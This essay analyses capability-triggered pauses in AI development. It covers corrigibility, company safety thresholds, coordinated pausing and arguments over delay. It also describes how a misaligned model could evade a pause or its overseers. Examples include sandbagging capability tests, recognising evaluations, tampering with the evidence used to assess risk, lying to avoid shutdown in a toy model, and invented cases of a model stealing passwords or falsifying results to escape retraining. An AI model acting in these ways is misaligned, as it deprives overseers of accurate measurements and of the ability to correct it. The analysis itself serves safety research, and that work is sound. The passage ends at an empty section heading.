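# Pausing AI development at capability thresholds when no fault has been found

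## What a capability-triggered pause is

A capability-triggered pause is a halt to the training, release or internal use of an AI model that begins when the model reaches a stated level of ability, regardless of what anyone knows or believes about its motives. For example, a developer might promise not to start a larger training run once its newest model can do the work of one of the company's research engineers, even if every test of the model's conduct has found no problems. Since September 2023, several AI companies have published safety policies that contain roughly this kind of pause, and some critics want laws to require such pauses.

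Much of the theory of AI control concerns whether a capable system would let people retrain it or switch it off. Even if it would, somebody has to give the order, and people rarely order a repair to something that looks sound. If a model pursues aims its developers did not intend (called misalignment) and nobody has noticed, its readiness to accept correction does not help. A pause triggered by capability might help in some of these cases, because it takes effect even when nobody has found a fault.

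### Tolerating correction and helping with it

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a corrective intervention. They did not expect such cooperation by default. An agent with some goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to pursue it, so it has a reason to stop people from changing the goal or switching the agent off. Against that default they set four conditions. A corrigible system must

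- tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- make no attempt to manipulate or deceive them;
- tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage;
- preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

The attraction, as Nayebi (2026) explains, is that developers don't have to write down all of human value. They only need the system to stay open to correction if it goes wrong, though this works only if someone notices that it has.

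"Tolerate, and preferably assist" combines two very different standards. Weak corrigibility, or non-resistance, means that an AI does not act to prevent its correction, retraining or shutdown. Strong corrigibility, or active support of oversight, means that it helps its overseers find and fix its faults. The condition against deception belongs at least partly to strong corrigibility, because an AI can leave the off switch alone and still give a false account of itself. According to the online reference site Arbital, the falsehoods that count most are those about properties of the agent that would lead its operators to modify it. Soares and colleagues mention an especially bad case, in which an agent behaves as its programmers wish only until it is strong enough to escape correction.

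Later work often studies non-resistance by itself. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) limits the problem to building agents that shut down on request and do not try to prevent the request, leaving out non-deception, repair and preservation. This narrower scope is reasonable for a hard problem, but even a full solution would leave undetected faults in place, as the simplest model in the 2015 paper shows.

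In that model the agent acts once, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses, the agent scores by its ordinary goal, which may be flawed. If somebody presses, it collects a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down. A first action $a$ is then worth

$$E[U; a] = p(\text{no press}; a)\cdot v(a) + p(\text{press}; a)\cdot c$$

where $v(a)$ is the value of $a$ by the ordinary goal when the button stays unpressed. If $c$ is too low, the agent gains by preventing a press, and if $c$ is too high, it gains by provoking one. Soares and colleagues balance the two, in this simple case, by setting $c$ equal to the most the agent could get with the button unpressed.

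Suppose the ordinary goal is worth 10 points, and lying to the programmers lowers that by 1 point but cuts the chance of a press from 50 percent to 10 percent. With $c$ at 0, honesty has an expected value of 5 and lying 8.1, so the agent lies. With $c$ at 10, honesty has an expected value of 10 and lying 9.1, so the agent has no reason to lie. Now suppose the programmers have missed the flaw in the goal, so there is no chance of a press unless the agent points it out. Silence is worth 10. If pointing out the flaw takes effort worth 1 point and makes a press 90 percent likely, its expected value is 9.9, so the balanced agent stays silent about the flaw even though it does not resist the programmers.

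This is a toy model, and its inventors said that none of their proposals met all their requirements. One requirement was that an agent should not cause its own shutdown. They reasonably worried that an agent too fond of the reward might do deliberate harm to get someone to press the button. But an agent that reports its own fault also causes its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops the requirement, arguing that encouraging shutdown need not be undesirable when the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

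In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) treat obedience and vigilance as separate conditions. Obedience means that the system follows a shutdown command. Vigilance means that a command arrives when it should, which *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) restates as whenever the expected utility of continuing is negative. Under a restricted set of interventions, Carey and Everitt prove that a system is non-obstructive (roughly, people do at least as well with it running as with it shut down) if and only if it has both properties. Their proof constructs cases in which lacking either property causes arbitrarily large harm, so even a perfectly obedient system can do unlimited harm if no command comes.

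An AI that actively supports oversight could warn its overseers, but only about faults it recognises in itself, and overseers who cannot see a fault may be no better able to tell whether the model is being candid. Better fault detection would also help, within limits. The remaining option is to order a pause on some ground other than a fault, which would give a non-resisting model an order to comply with.

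### A worked commitment

Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay its work as needed until they are. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through an example. Karnofsky was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and in 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, develop the idea. He discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic.

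In his example, the capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is an AI's ability to coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. He adds in his notes that the person would have no deep expertise, probably a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and that a substantial chance could mean, for instance, above 10 percent.

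Once a model has that ability, the developer may deploy it only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice. The developer may store it only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet these conditions must not deploy or store the model until it can. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing further development as soon as there are warning signs. A company that waited until a model reached the threshold would already have a model it had promised not to store.

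The best way to tell whether a model is near a weapons threshold would be to give novices the model and some basic equipment and count how many produced a weapon, but nobody can run that experiment. Testers instead use substitutes, from laboratory tasks with harmless materials to written questions on biology. Most of these are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them is probably well short of the threshold, while passing shows only that a model may be near it. Because of this uncertainty, the duty takes effect some distance below the threshold, and this margin is called the buffer. In Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by Karnofsky, the company planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that a model could grow from one test to the next without passing the level of concern.

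Under an if-then commitment, a developer pauses only if its safeguards are not ready in time. Karnofsky presents these commitments as a way to prepare for AI risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show a threshold had been crossed. They applied heightened safeguards as a precaution but did not pause.

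### Trigger, halt and release

A pause has three parts. The trigger is the measurement that starts it, the halt is the period when work stops, and the release is the condition that ends it. A policy can define one part exactly and leave another vague. Karnofsky's example defines the release fairly exactly, with work resuming when determined users fail to extract the advice and thieves are unlikely to get the weights.

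"Halt" can mean stopping different kinds of work. A developer can decline to begin a new pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. That delays a more capable successor but leaves the current model in use. The developer can stop reinforcement learning, a later stage that changes a model's skills and behavior by rewarding good outputs. It can withhold a model from public release. Or it can stop its own staff from using the model to write code and run experiments.

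Existing policies differ in whether they include conditions for halting deployment, development or both. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Six had both. Under OpenAI's policy, a model at the "High" level may not be deployed until its safeguards are sufficient, while at "Critical" the company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. Amazon promises to withhold deployment, but METR does not list it among the companies with a condition for halting development. METR's count includes a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. The new version no longer contains the promise to pause, as PC Gamer reported in *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous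 AI development*.

A company can have a pause clause without firmly committing to pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies on whether they had a clear policy of stopping development when safeguards fell short. Four scored 50 percent, and the other eight scored 25 percent or less. xAI, one of the four, had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

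### Three kinds of trigger

Companies can also stop work for reasons unrelated to a capability threshold, and news reports tend to call every kind of stop a pause. Three invented cases show how the main kinds differ.

A capability trigger is a commitment to pause development when a model gains a specified ability, even if the model has shown no fault. Suppose a company has promised to stop once a model can break into well-defended computer systems unaided. Its new model does so in a test, and the company cancels its next pretraining run even though the model has followed every instruction it ever received.

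At another company, staff ask a model to clear old files from a server, and the logs show that it also copied passwords to an outside account. This observed incident triggers a pause in internal use while the company investigates.

A third company's testers tell a model that a certain result will lead to its retraining, and the model falsifies the result. The company doesn't release the model because it failed an alignment test, which measures what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

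The stolen passwords and the falsified result are both signs of a fault. Only the capability trigger can pause work on a model that has shown no such signs, so it is the only one that helps against a fault that has left no trace. But it stops a sound model just as readily as a dangerous one. It also depends on someone measuring the capability correctly, and a model could spoil the measurement by underperforming on purpose.

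Some real policies include alignment tests. xAI's acceptance criterion for deployment, as quoted by METR, includes a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. Even a much stricter limit would catch only the behaviour that appears during the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models are increasingly likely to recognise some tasks as evaluations and behave differently in them, and it warns that a team of testers finding no risk does not mean the risk is low. The European Union's code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, while including what it tends to do is optional.

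### From misuse to the model's own aims

Most of the thresholds now in force concern harm that people could do with a model's help. The three threats METR found most often were help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposed six thresholds. The first five describe a model that makes someone else more dangerous: an amateur seeking weapons, a state seeking weapons, a professional persuader, a state's hackers, or anyone looking for software flaws. The sixth is the automation or dramatic acceleration of AI research. Karnofsky chose the six partly for the scale of the possible damage (a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion) and partly because each could guide the design of a test.

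This method suits misuse because the bad intention comes from a person, and a developer with millions of users can assume that a few of them mean harm. Testers can examine the remaining uncertainties, which are whether the model can help those users and whether they can get that help. Safeguards limit access to the help, and a hired team can attack them and report whether it got through.

When the worry is the model itself, any harmful intention would be inside the system under test, and no one can assume it is present or absent. So the threshold has to describe what a model could do to its overseers if it wanted to. Google DeepMind has drafted thresholds of this kind, which it marks as exploratory and which METR reproduces. At the lower level, a model understands its own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without further safeguards, the company cannot rule out that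 it would significantly undermine human control. At the higher level, the company cannot rule this out even while it monitors the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. Neither level requires evidence that the model wants to undermine human control, so both are capability triggers. OpenAI lists related abilities, such as undermining safeguards and distorting test results, but only as subjects for research, without the thresholds and required safeguards of its main categories.

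The safeguards also differ between misuse and misaligned aims. Refusal training stops a customer from getting instructions for a weapon, and locked-down storage stops a thief, but neither does much about a misaligned model that already runs on the developer's own machines and writes the developer's code. Withholding public release removes most of the exposure to misuse. It may do little about misaligned aims, for which a halt to internal use or to training matters more. METR gives another reason to stop training in particular, which is that developers can detect and address some faults only during training, such as a model that only pretends to share their objectives.

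Automating AI research raises both worries. Google DeepMind classes it as a misuse risk, because misuse of models that speed up AI progress could lead to other powerful systems spreading or being developed unsafely. But a model able to do that research could also build its successors and help write the tests they must pass. If it had an undetected fault, it would be well placed to pass it on to them.

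## Four views of what such a pause can do

People disagree about whether a capability-triggered pause would help with an undetected fault that passes from one model to its successors, which is a hard case for any safety measure. The most hopeful argue that such a pause needs neither a known fault nor a cooperative AI. Critics reply that it does rely on the AI's honesty, that it will start too late, or that a company pausing alone would make everyone less safe. Many of these people accept parts of more than one argument, and several work at Anthropic, which has a commercial stake in the answer.

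### Limiting harm without knowing the motive

A model that cannot break into a power grid will not black out a city that way, whatever it wants. More generally, the chance that a model causes a catastrophe is the chance that it is able to, multiplied by the chance that it does so if it is able:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{able})\cdot P(\text{acts}\mid\text{able})$$

Alignment work aims to make a model less likely to cause harm when it is able to, which depends on the model's motives. A cap on capability makes the model less likely to be able to cause harm in the first place. If a developer keeps that probability to 1 percent, the risk from the model is at most 1 percent, even if it would certainly cause harm given the chance. That limit holds even if the model has faults that nobody has found.

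Ability is also easier to test than motive, according to Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). (RSP stands for responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's name for its own if-then policy.) He distinguishes capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do a task if it tried, from safety evaluations, which test when it would actually try. He thought that fine-tuning (extra training on the task) could make capability evaluations reliable with enough careful engineering, but nobody yet knew how to do the same for safety evaluations.

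His plan follows from that difference. Developers can show that a weaker model is safe by showing that it is too weak to take over. For stronger models, he wanted policies to state that no adequate safety test exists and to leave an explicit gap for one. Researchers would fill the gap once they understood models' inner workings well enough to rule out deception. If a model that might be able to take over arrived before then, developers would stop scaling.

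Hubinger, who now heads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, disclosed that he worked there and had helped draft its policy. His case was partly political. He argued that developers and governments give up possible future gains more readily than present ones, so they will more easily accept a pause that begins at a later capability level. People who doubt that current methods will ever produce dangerous models can accept it too, since they expect never to reach the threshold. And anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop presumably has in mind a condition for ending it, and could ask developers to write that condition into their policies.

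People carry out the halt. Executives cancel a training run, engineers give the machines to another project, and the finance department stops paying for more. The successor can't resist any of this because nobody has trained it.

Two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, worked out what a pause across the whole industry might look like. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), proposed five steps, in which a model "fails" a test by showing a dangerous ability:

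1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models, meaning roughly those close to or beyond the best existing ones, for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training it and pauses work on similar models.
3. The developer or an auditor tells the other developers, who pause work on similar models of their own.
4. Researchers contain the model, find out why it failed and put safety precautions in place.
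5. Developers resume when they reach certain safety thresholds.

This halt is broader than most company policies describe. Developers would stop training, withhold the failed model and similar ones from release, restrict access to similar models already in use, and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett don't define "similar" or specify the danger threshold. The threshold has to be high because the intervention is so intrusive, but low enough to catch dangerous models.

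They meant only dangerous capabilities to trigger the scheme, though they note that alignment tests could also do so in principle. It could be implemented through public pressure, an agreement between developers, a shared auditor or a legal duty. Under the first three, developers may break antitrust law if they agree with competitors to hold back products. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

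Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, made a wider case for "capability restraint" in a 2026 essay. He uses the term to mean holding back AI development to give safety work more time. He argues that if humanity will survive some realistic scenarios only by slowing down, then people who rule out slowing down are planning to die in those scenarios. He wants restraint to apply afresh at each level of capability, with a workable route to approval for the next, rather than one long pause followed by a return to the race.

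Carlsmith also considers the harm of delay, which matters because a capability trigger stops sound models as well as faulty ones. Safe superintelligence might greatly reduce other dangers, from disease to nuclear war, and every year of delay leaves people exposed to them. He puts the background risk at about 0.75 percent a year for an individual's death and 0.1 percent a year for an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI. So another year of pausing is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose interests count.

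A first year of delay that cut the risk from 20 percent to 17 would easily pass the test, while a later year that cut it from 10 percent to 9.95 would fail. Carlsmith expects the test to favour at least a few years of delay, but probably not decades. Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis Carlsmith discusses, considers only people alive now and concludes that a slowdown of a few years is about the most they should want.

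The case for a cap is weakest in its use of the word "able", because what a model can do depends on what people have given it as well as on its skill. The threshold for misaligned systems in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes models that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, but only "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A moderately capable model with free access to a company's servers may be more dangerous than a highly capable one that is kept isolated. A cap on test scores therefore limits harm only if someone also limits access.

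Developers also have to measure the right abilities. Hubinger thought this hardly mattered because most dangerous capabilities should increase together, and he pointed out that researchers can check whether they do. His assumption is reasonable on average, but it would fail if even one ability developed well ahead of the rest. Ability and motive are also sometimes hard to separate. Alaga and Schuett list power-seeking behaviour as a possible dangerous capability, but they define it as active efforts to gain power, which describes what a model tries to do.

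### What the pause still asks of the AI

The reply that a pause does depend on the AI is more an objection than the position of a distinct group. Most of its premises come from people who support capability thresholds and treat this dependence as something to manage.

Hubinger defines a capability evaluation as a measure of what a model could do if it were trying, so the result depends on whether the testers got it to try. He asked for evidence that tests would not be sandbagged, and suggested that developers commit to using an external auditor. But an auditor is a better guard against a company that tests half-heartedly than against a model that holds back during the tests.

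A test can be right about most models and still miss many of the misaligned ones. Suppose 100 models cross a threshold, 10 of them are misaligned, and half of those 10 successfully hide their ability. The trigger fires for 95 of the 100 models, but for only 5 of the 10 misaligned ones. Ordinary measurement errors affect aligned and misaligned models alike, whereas these errors are concentrated in the cases that the pause is for.

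The AI's conduct may also matter during containment. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, researchers isolate the failed model, perhaps by cutting its computers off from outside networks, and guard it against theft, eventually with security good enough to stop a nation state. Isolation, if it works, doesn't need the model's consent. But the researchers then examine the model and try to make it safer, for instance by retraining it, which raises the corrigibility problem. Soares and colleagues worried about an agent that behaves well only until it is strong enough to escape correction. Such an agent would appear to improve under this treatment.

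AI systems may also compromise the evidence people use to decide whether to stop and when to restart. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". It expects that by the time models can automate AI research, they may be doing much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments. It recommends very high standards of evidence at that point, because it assumes AI systems may have tampered with much of the key material.

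One reader of Hubinger's essay *RSPs are pauses done right* objected that people should expect any suite of tests to be insufficient, so a good policy needs explicit conditions beyond evaluations. Another feared that demanding concrete proposals would focus attention on what researchers can already measure, until they forgot how much they are unable to measure.

These problems are serious, but they affect some parts of a pause more than others. The model's honesty matters when the developer measures the model and again when the developer decides whether to resume. It makes no difference to the cancellation of a future training run once executives have decided on it. Even the measurement may be safe, because a model has to be fairly capable to fake a test convincingly, and a low enough threshold could catch models before they can do so. But if models learn to fake tests before they gain the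 dangerous abilities, the buffer has to cover both.

Developers could also use a trigger that requires less of the model. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (Rosario, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*).

An honest test also requires less cooperation than it may seem. A model that hides an ability so that it won't be retrained is acting to prevent its correction, so it is already violating non-resistance. A non-resistant model would not do that, though it might still underperform for some other reason. But this kind of resistance looks just like inability, whereas people would probably notice a model resisting shutdown.

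### Too late, or too easy to argue away

Others think capability thresholds are the wrong basis for a limit. *Alex Amadori's Shortform* argues that survival requires worldwide restrictions on developing powerful AI, and that restricting its deployment is not enough. Amadori works at ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed an international treaty in 2025. According to Carlsmith, it aims only to halt further progress, and assumes that the United States and China would push for it together. Yudkowsky and Soares, also of MIRI, want to use the time to enhance human intelligence, because they doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to align a superintelligence. Soares, the lead author of *Corrigibility*, worked on alignment for years before arguing for a halt. MIRI and ControlAI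 have both staked their reputations on the claim that superintelligence is dangerous.

The argument that thresholds are triggered too late relies on AI speeding up its own development. A model below the threshold can still help researchers build the next one, so progress speeds up as the threshold gets closer. Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how little time this could leave. Anthropic will treat it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that automation plausibly explains.

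In Anthropic's example, normal progress multiplies effective compute by 9 in a year, so doubled progress would multiply it by about 81. The sixfold buffer in the company's original policy would last about ten months at the normal rate and five at the doubled rate. A company that waited to observe the doubling would already have used up some of that time. Anthropic concedes that adding earlier thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible.

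Critics complain that thresholds can be argued away because a company that writes its own threshold can also interpret it, and amend it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. It says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its recommendations ask developers for a strong argument that their systems are safe. It adds that one actor's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's. A developer that wants to release a valuable model can usually find someone who thinks its argument is strong.

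Limits on computing power are harder to dispute. Officials can count chips without testing any model, and a limit on the size of a training run applies before the model exists. The most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers, including ASML, which makes the machines that print them, and TSMC, which manufactures them. Large data centres are also hard to hide.

Regulators could instead base a limit on time. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb, so that other governments could notice a breach and respond. For AI, they would estimate how long a well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to dangerous ones, and set the limit to leave enough warning. If today's best models already left too little warning, their developers would have to delete them.

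Limits on computing power become less effective as methods improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years. Given the uncertainty in the estimate, it could take anywhere from about 17 months to nearly four years. A pause would probably slow the improvement in methods too, since researchers need compute for experiments. Governments would still have to keep tightening the limits, and they would find secret research much harder to police than data centres. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could keep the limits effective for at least a few years, but he doubts it could do so for decades.

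If a halt can last only a few years for political reasons, starting immediately would use up those years on weaker models, and safety researchers generally learn more from models that resemble the dangerous ones. Governments under pressure can also raise a limit on computing power, but outsiders can more easily see when someone has raised or broken it.

Some supporters of thresholds are close to this position. In his 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky described an ideal pause that covered general improvements in AI capability, new methods that contribute to them, and the production of hardware for large training runs. The pause would end when people knew how to go somewhat further with negligible catastrophic risk, and begin again before they went beyond that. He thought it plausible that the world should spend decades either paused or taking small steps between pauses. He seems to disagree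 with those who want to stop now at least as much about what is politically possible as about what would be best.

### When only one company stops

Anthropic's old promise to pause applied regardless of what its competitors did. In the policy that dropped it, Anthropic argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers. It says that if one developer stopped to put safety measures in place while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

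*The Checklist*, an essay on safety planning written from inside Anthropic, similarly states that the company's safety work "depends in large part on our access to frontier technology". This is at least partly right, because a company without a strong model can't study how strong models misbehave, and other developers may pay less attention to its advice.

The argument is also very convenient for a company that sells AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and a long pause could cost its new shareholders a great deal. This conflict of interest is a reason to check the logic closely, though it doesn't refute the argument.

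If three developers have independent risks of causing a catastrophe, 5 percent for the careful one and 10 percent for each of the others, the total risk is about 23 percent. If the careful developer pauses and nothing else changes, the total falls to 19 percent. The pause would raise the total risk only if the rivals' risks rose from 10 percent to more than about 12 percent each. That might happen if the rivals had been borrowing the careful developer's safety methods, or if it had been holding the industry to a higher standard. The argument that its pause would make matters worse therefore depends on how large that influence is. Any developer can make this argument about itself, since each can believe that it is the careful one.

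A company that is six months ahead can pause for up to six months without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls burning a lead. Anthropic's worry applies fully only to companies that pause for longer than their lead or have no lead.

Carlsmith uses an example with two countries to show when holding back makes sense. If your country builds superintelligence and its rival does not, there is a 50 percent chance of extinction, and otherwise your country shapes the world order. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60 percent, and otherwise the rival shapes the world order. If neither rushes, the chance falls to 10 percent, and the world order would be somewhere between those two outcomes.

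Score extinction as 0, an order led by your country as 1, and an order led by the rival as $x$, somewhere between 0 and 1. Put the in-between order halfway, at $(1+x)/2$. When the rival rushes, holding back is worth $0.4x$, while rushing and winning is worth 0.5, so you should rush. When the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 0.5, but holding back as well is worth

$$0.9\cdot\frac{1+x}{2} = 0.45(1+x)$$

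which is more than 0.5 whenever $x$ is above one ninth. Unless you think a world led by your rival is almost as bad as extinction, you should hold back if it does.

Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side does best by matching the other, so both rushing and both holding back are stable. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side gains by rushing whatever the other does. The difference matters for Anthropic's argument because expectations can be self-fulfilling in a stag hunt. A company that announces it will never pause alone gives its rivals one more reason to expect a race. Promising to pause if the others do would make them less likely to expect one. Anthropic has made some commitments that depend on its competitors in this way.

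Carlsmith doesn't claim that the real situation is a stag hunt. A country or company that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush ahead no matter what others do. That is a reason to prefer binding rules, at least within one country, where he thinks regulation could work much as it does for aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies planes without building them, and manufacturers still compete. A regulator overseeing rival states would need access to secrets that each side wants to keep from the other. He also worries that enforcing restraint worldwide would concentrate power, or let authoritarian countries catch up.

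Anthropic likewise wants outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments, ideally under similar rules in different countries. According to UA.News, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says only a law can ensure that companies comply widely. Even so, Anthropic slowed down somewhat without waiting for one. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reported that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and keep new frontier models out of some research for 14 days after training. OpenAI said that its own pause, in September, had hurt its competitive position. A company can evidently accept the drawbacks of a short pause while still believing that a long one would backfire.

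### Five questions

The four views differ on the trigger, the halt, the protection gained, the release, and whether developers follow the rules.

People disagree about whether testers can tell that a model has reached the threshold for a pause if it deliberately underperforms. Hubinger thought fine-tuning would largely solve this problem. Those who doubt that need to base the trigger on either a measurement the model can't distort or a limit on computing power that applies before there is a model to test.

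Everyone agrees that people can cancel a training run that has not started. The effect of a halt is less clear when it covers a model already in use, particularly one that writes the developer's code or runs part of its security. The more work the developer has handed to the AI before pausing, the more the halt may depend on the AI.

How much a pause protects against an undetected fault depends on when the fault becomes dangerous. If it would first become dangerous in the next, more capable model, not building that model prevents the harm for as long as the pause lasts. If an existing model is already capable enough to exploit the access it has, pausing training does not remove the danger. The pause can still give researchers time to find the fault, but only if they have a method that might reveal it.

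Ending the pause may be the hardest part for those who want it to work without knowing the model's motives. The capability level that justified stopping can't also justify resuming, because the next model will be more capable still. Someone has to show either that safeguards will hold against a hostile model or that the model is not hostile. Showing that it is not hostile requires reliable safety evaluations, which Hubinger said did not exist. MIRI would wait for people clever enough to do the work, while Carlsmith would accept less than proof once another year of waiting would do more harm than good.

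Developers may not keep to the rules when stopping becomes expensive. Supporters of voluntary thresholds expected governments to turn them into law, and Hubinger made that a step in his plan. A reader who revisited Hubinger's essay at the start of 2025 saw no likely path to such laws in time, and thought voluntary policies were unlikely to make a company pause alone until it reached a reasonable level of safety. If that reader was right, even a threshold that is triggered on time protects people only if other developers or a government give the company a reason to respect it.

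## Whether the trigger works without the model's honest effort

A capability threshold protects people only if someone notices in time that a model has reached it. Most company policies rely on tests in which the model is scored on problems related to the dangerous ability. The score depends on how capable the model is, how skilled the testers are, and how hard the model tries. If a misaligned model can avoid a pause by trying less hard, the pause depends on the model's cooperation, which its supporters hoped not to need.

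Developers could instead base the trigger on the computing power used in training, how well the model predicts text, or how fast AI research is moving. These measures depend less on the model's effort, but they are also less direct indicators of the abilities people worry about.

| Trigger | What people measure | When they get a reading | Can the model look weaker than it is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task tests | Scores on problems related to the dangerous ability | Mostly after training | Yes, by underperforming on purpose |
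| Training compute | The number of calculations in the training run | Before training starts | No |
| Perplexity | How well the model predicts text it has not seen | During pretraining | Probably not, if developers measure it before later training |
| Pace of AI research | How quickly AI capabilities improve | Once AI has begun to speed up the work | Partly, if the measure of progress uses task tests |

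### How big the buffer has to be

Suppose a developer scores a dangerous ability on a 100-point scale and sets the threshold at 70. To be safe, it stops work when a model scores 60, which leaves a buffer of 10 points. Three things can use up that buffer:

- the elicitation shortfall, $e$, which is the number of points that testers fail to draw out of a model because of poor prompts, missing tools or too little time;
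- deliberate underperformance, $s$, which is the number of points that the model holds back;
- growth between tests, $g\cdot t$, where the model or its successors gain $g$ points a month and $t$ months pass between tests.

A model with a true ability of $A$ scores $A - e - s$. On the day of a test, the trigger therefore fires only if $A$ is at least $70 - b + e + s$, where $b$ is the buffer. A model that just misses that level can gain another $g\cdot t$ points before anyone tests it again. So the trigger is sure to fire in time only if

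$$b \ge e + s + g\cdot t$$

With a shortfall of 6 points and no other error, the trigger fires when the true ability is 66, which is in time. If the model also holds back 15 points, the trigger fires at 81, well past the threshold. The trigger can also fire late when the model is honest. If ability grows by 2 points a month and testers run the test every quarter, a model just short of 66 does not set off the trigger and can reach 72 by the next test. The developer could fix this with a buffer of 12 points, or by testing every month so that the trigger fires at 68 at the latest.

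Testers can estimate the shortfall by giving a second team more time and better tools and seeing how far the score rises. They can estimate growth from earlier models, though they should expect the rate to increase if AI starts to speed up research. If scores rose 4 points a month instead of 2, quarterly tests would need another 6 points of buffer. These estimates may be wrong, but neither the shortfall nor the growth changes in response to the size of the buffer.

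Deliberate underperformance can exceed the buffer even after a developer widens it. A developer that discovers a model holding back 15 points might widen its buffer to 27, enough to cover all three errors in the example, but the next model could hold back 30. In the worst case, a model with a true ability of 70 scores zero. Only a 70-point buffer would cover that case, and it would stop every model, making the test pointless.

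Researchers have shown that models can deliberately underperform on tests. They may not do so routinely, but designers of a pause meant to guard against undetected faults can't assume that models will try their best. Fine-tuning may reduce the problem because it rewards the model for high scores, and Hubinger hoped it would make capability tests reliable. But testers can't confirm that a fine-tuned model isn't still hiding some of its capabilities.

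A developer could also try to stop models before they learn to hide their abilities. Suppose models can underperform convincingly once they reach 65 points. Below that level $s$ is zero, so the developer needs a trigger that fires by 65 instead of 70. With a shortfall of 6 points and quarterly growth of 6, the trigger must be set at 53, which is a buffer of 17. That might be acceptable. But if convincing underperformance begins at 40, the trigger must be set at 28, and the developer would stop many models that were far from dangerous. Nobody knows at what score convincing underperformance begins, and to find out, researchers would have to detect it in the models that are good at it.

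### Models that recognise a test

A model can deliberately do badly on safety tests while remaining useful to customers only if it can tell the tests from ordinary use. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over one experimental training run. A single run can't establish a general rate, and figures like these count only the awareness that researchers manage to detect. A model that recognises a test might also try harder rather than underperform. But the figures suggest that training can sometimes make models much better at recognising tests.

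The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found models recognising tests more often and exploiting loopholes in them. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), Pachocki, of OpenAI, expects models to become still more aware of when people are evaluating or training them, and expects current methods of checking their alignment to get worse.

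Exploiting a loophole usually raises a model's score, whereas holding back lowers it. These errors don't cancel out, because a harmless model that finds a shortcut may trigger an unnecessary pause, while a dangerous model that holds back avoids one.

### Counting compute before the model exists

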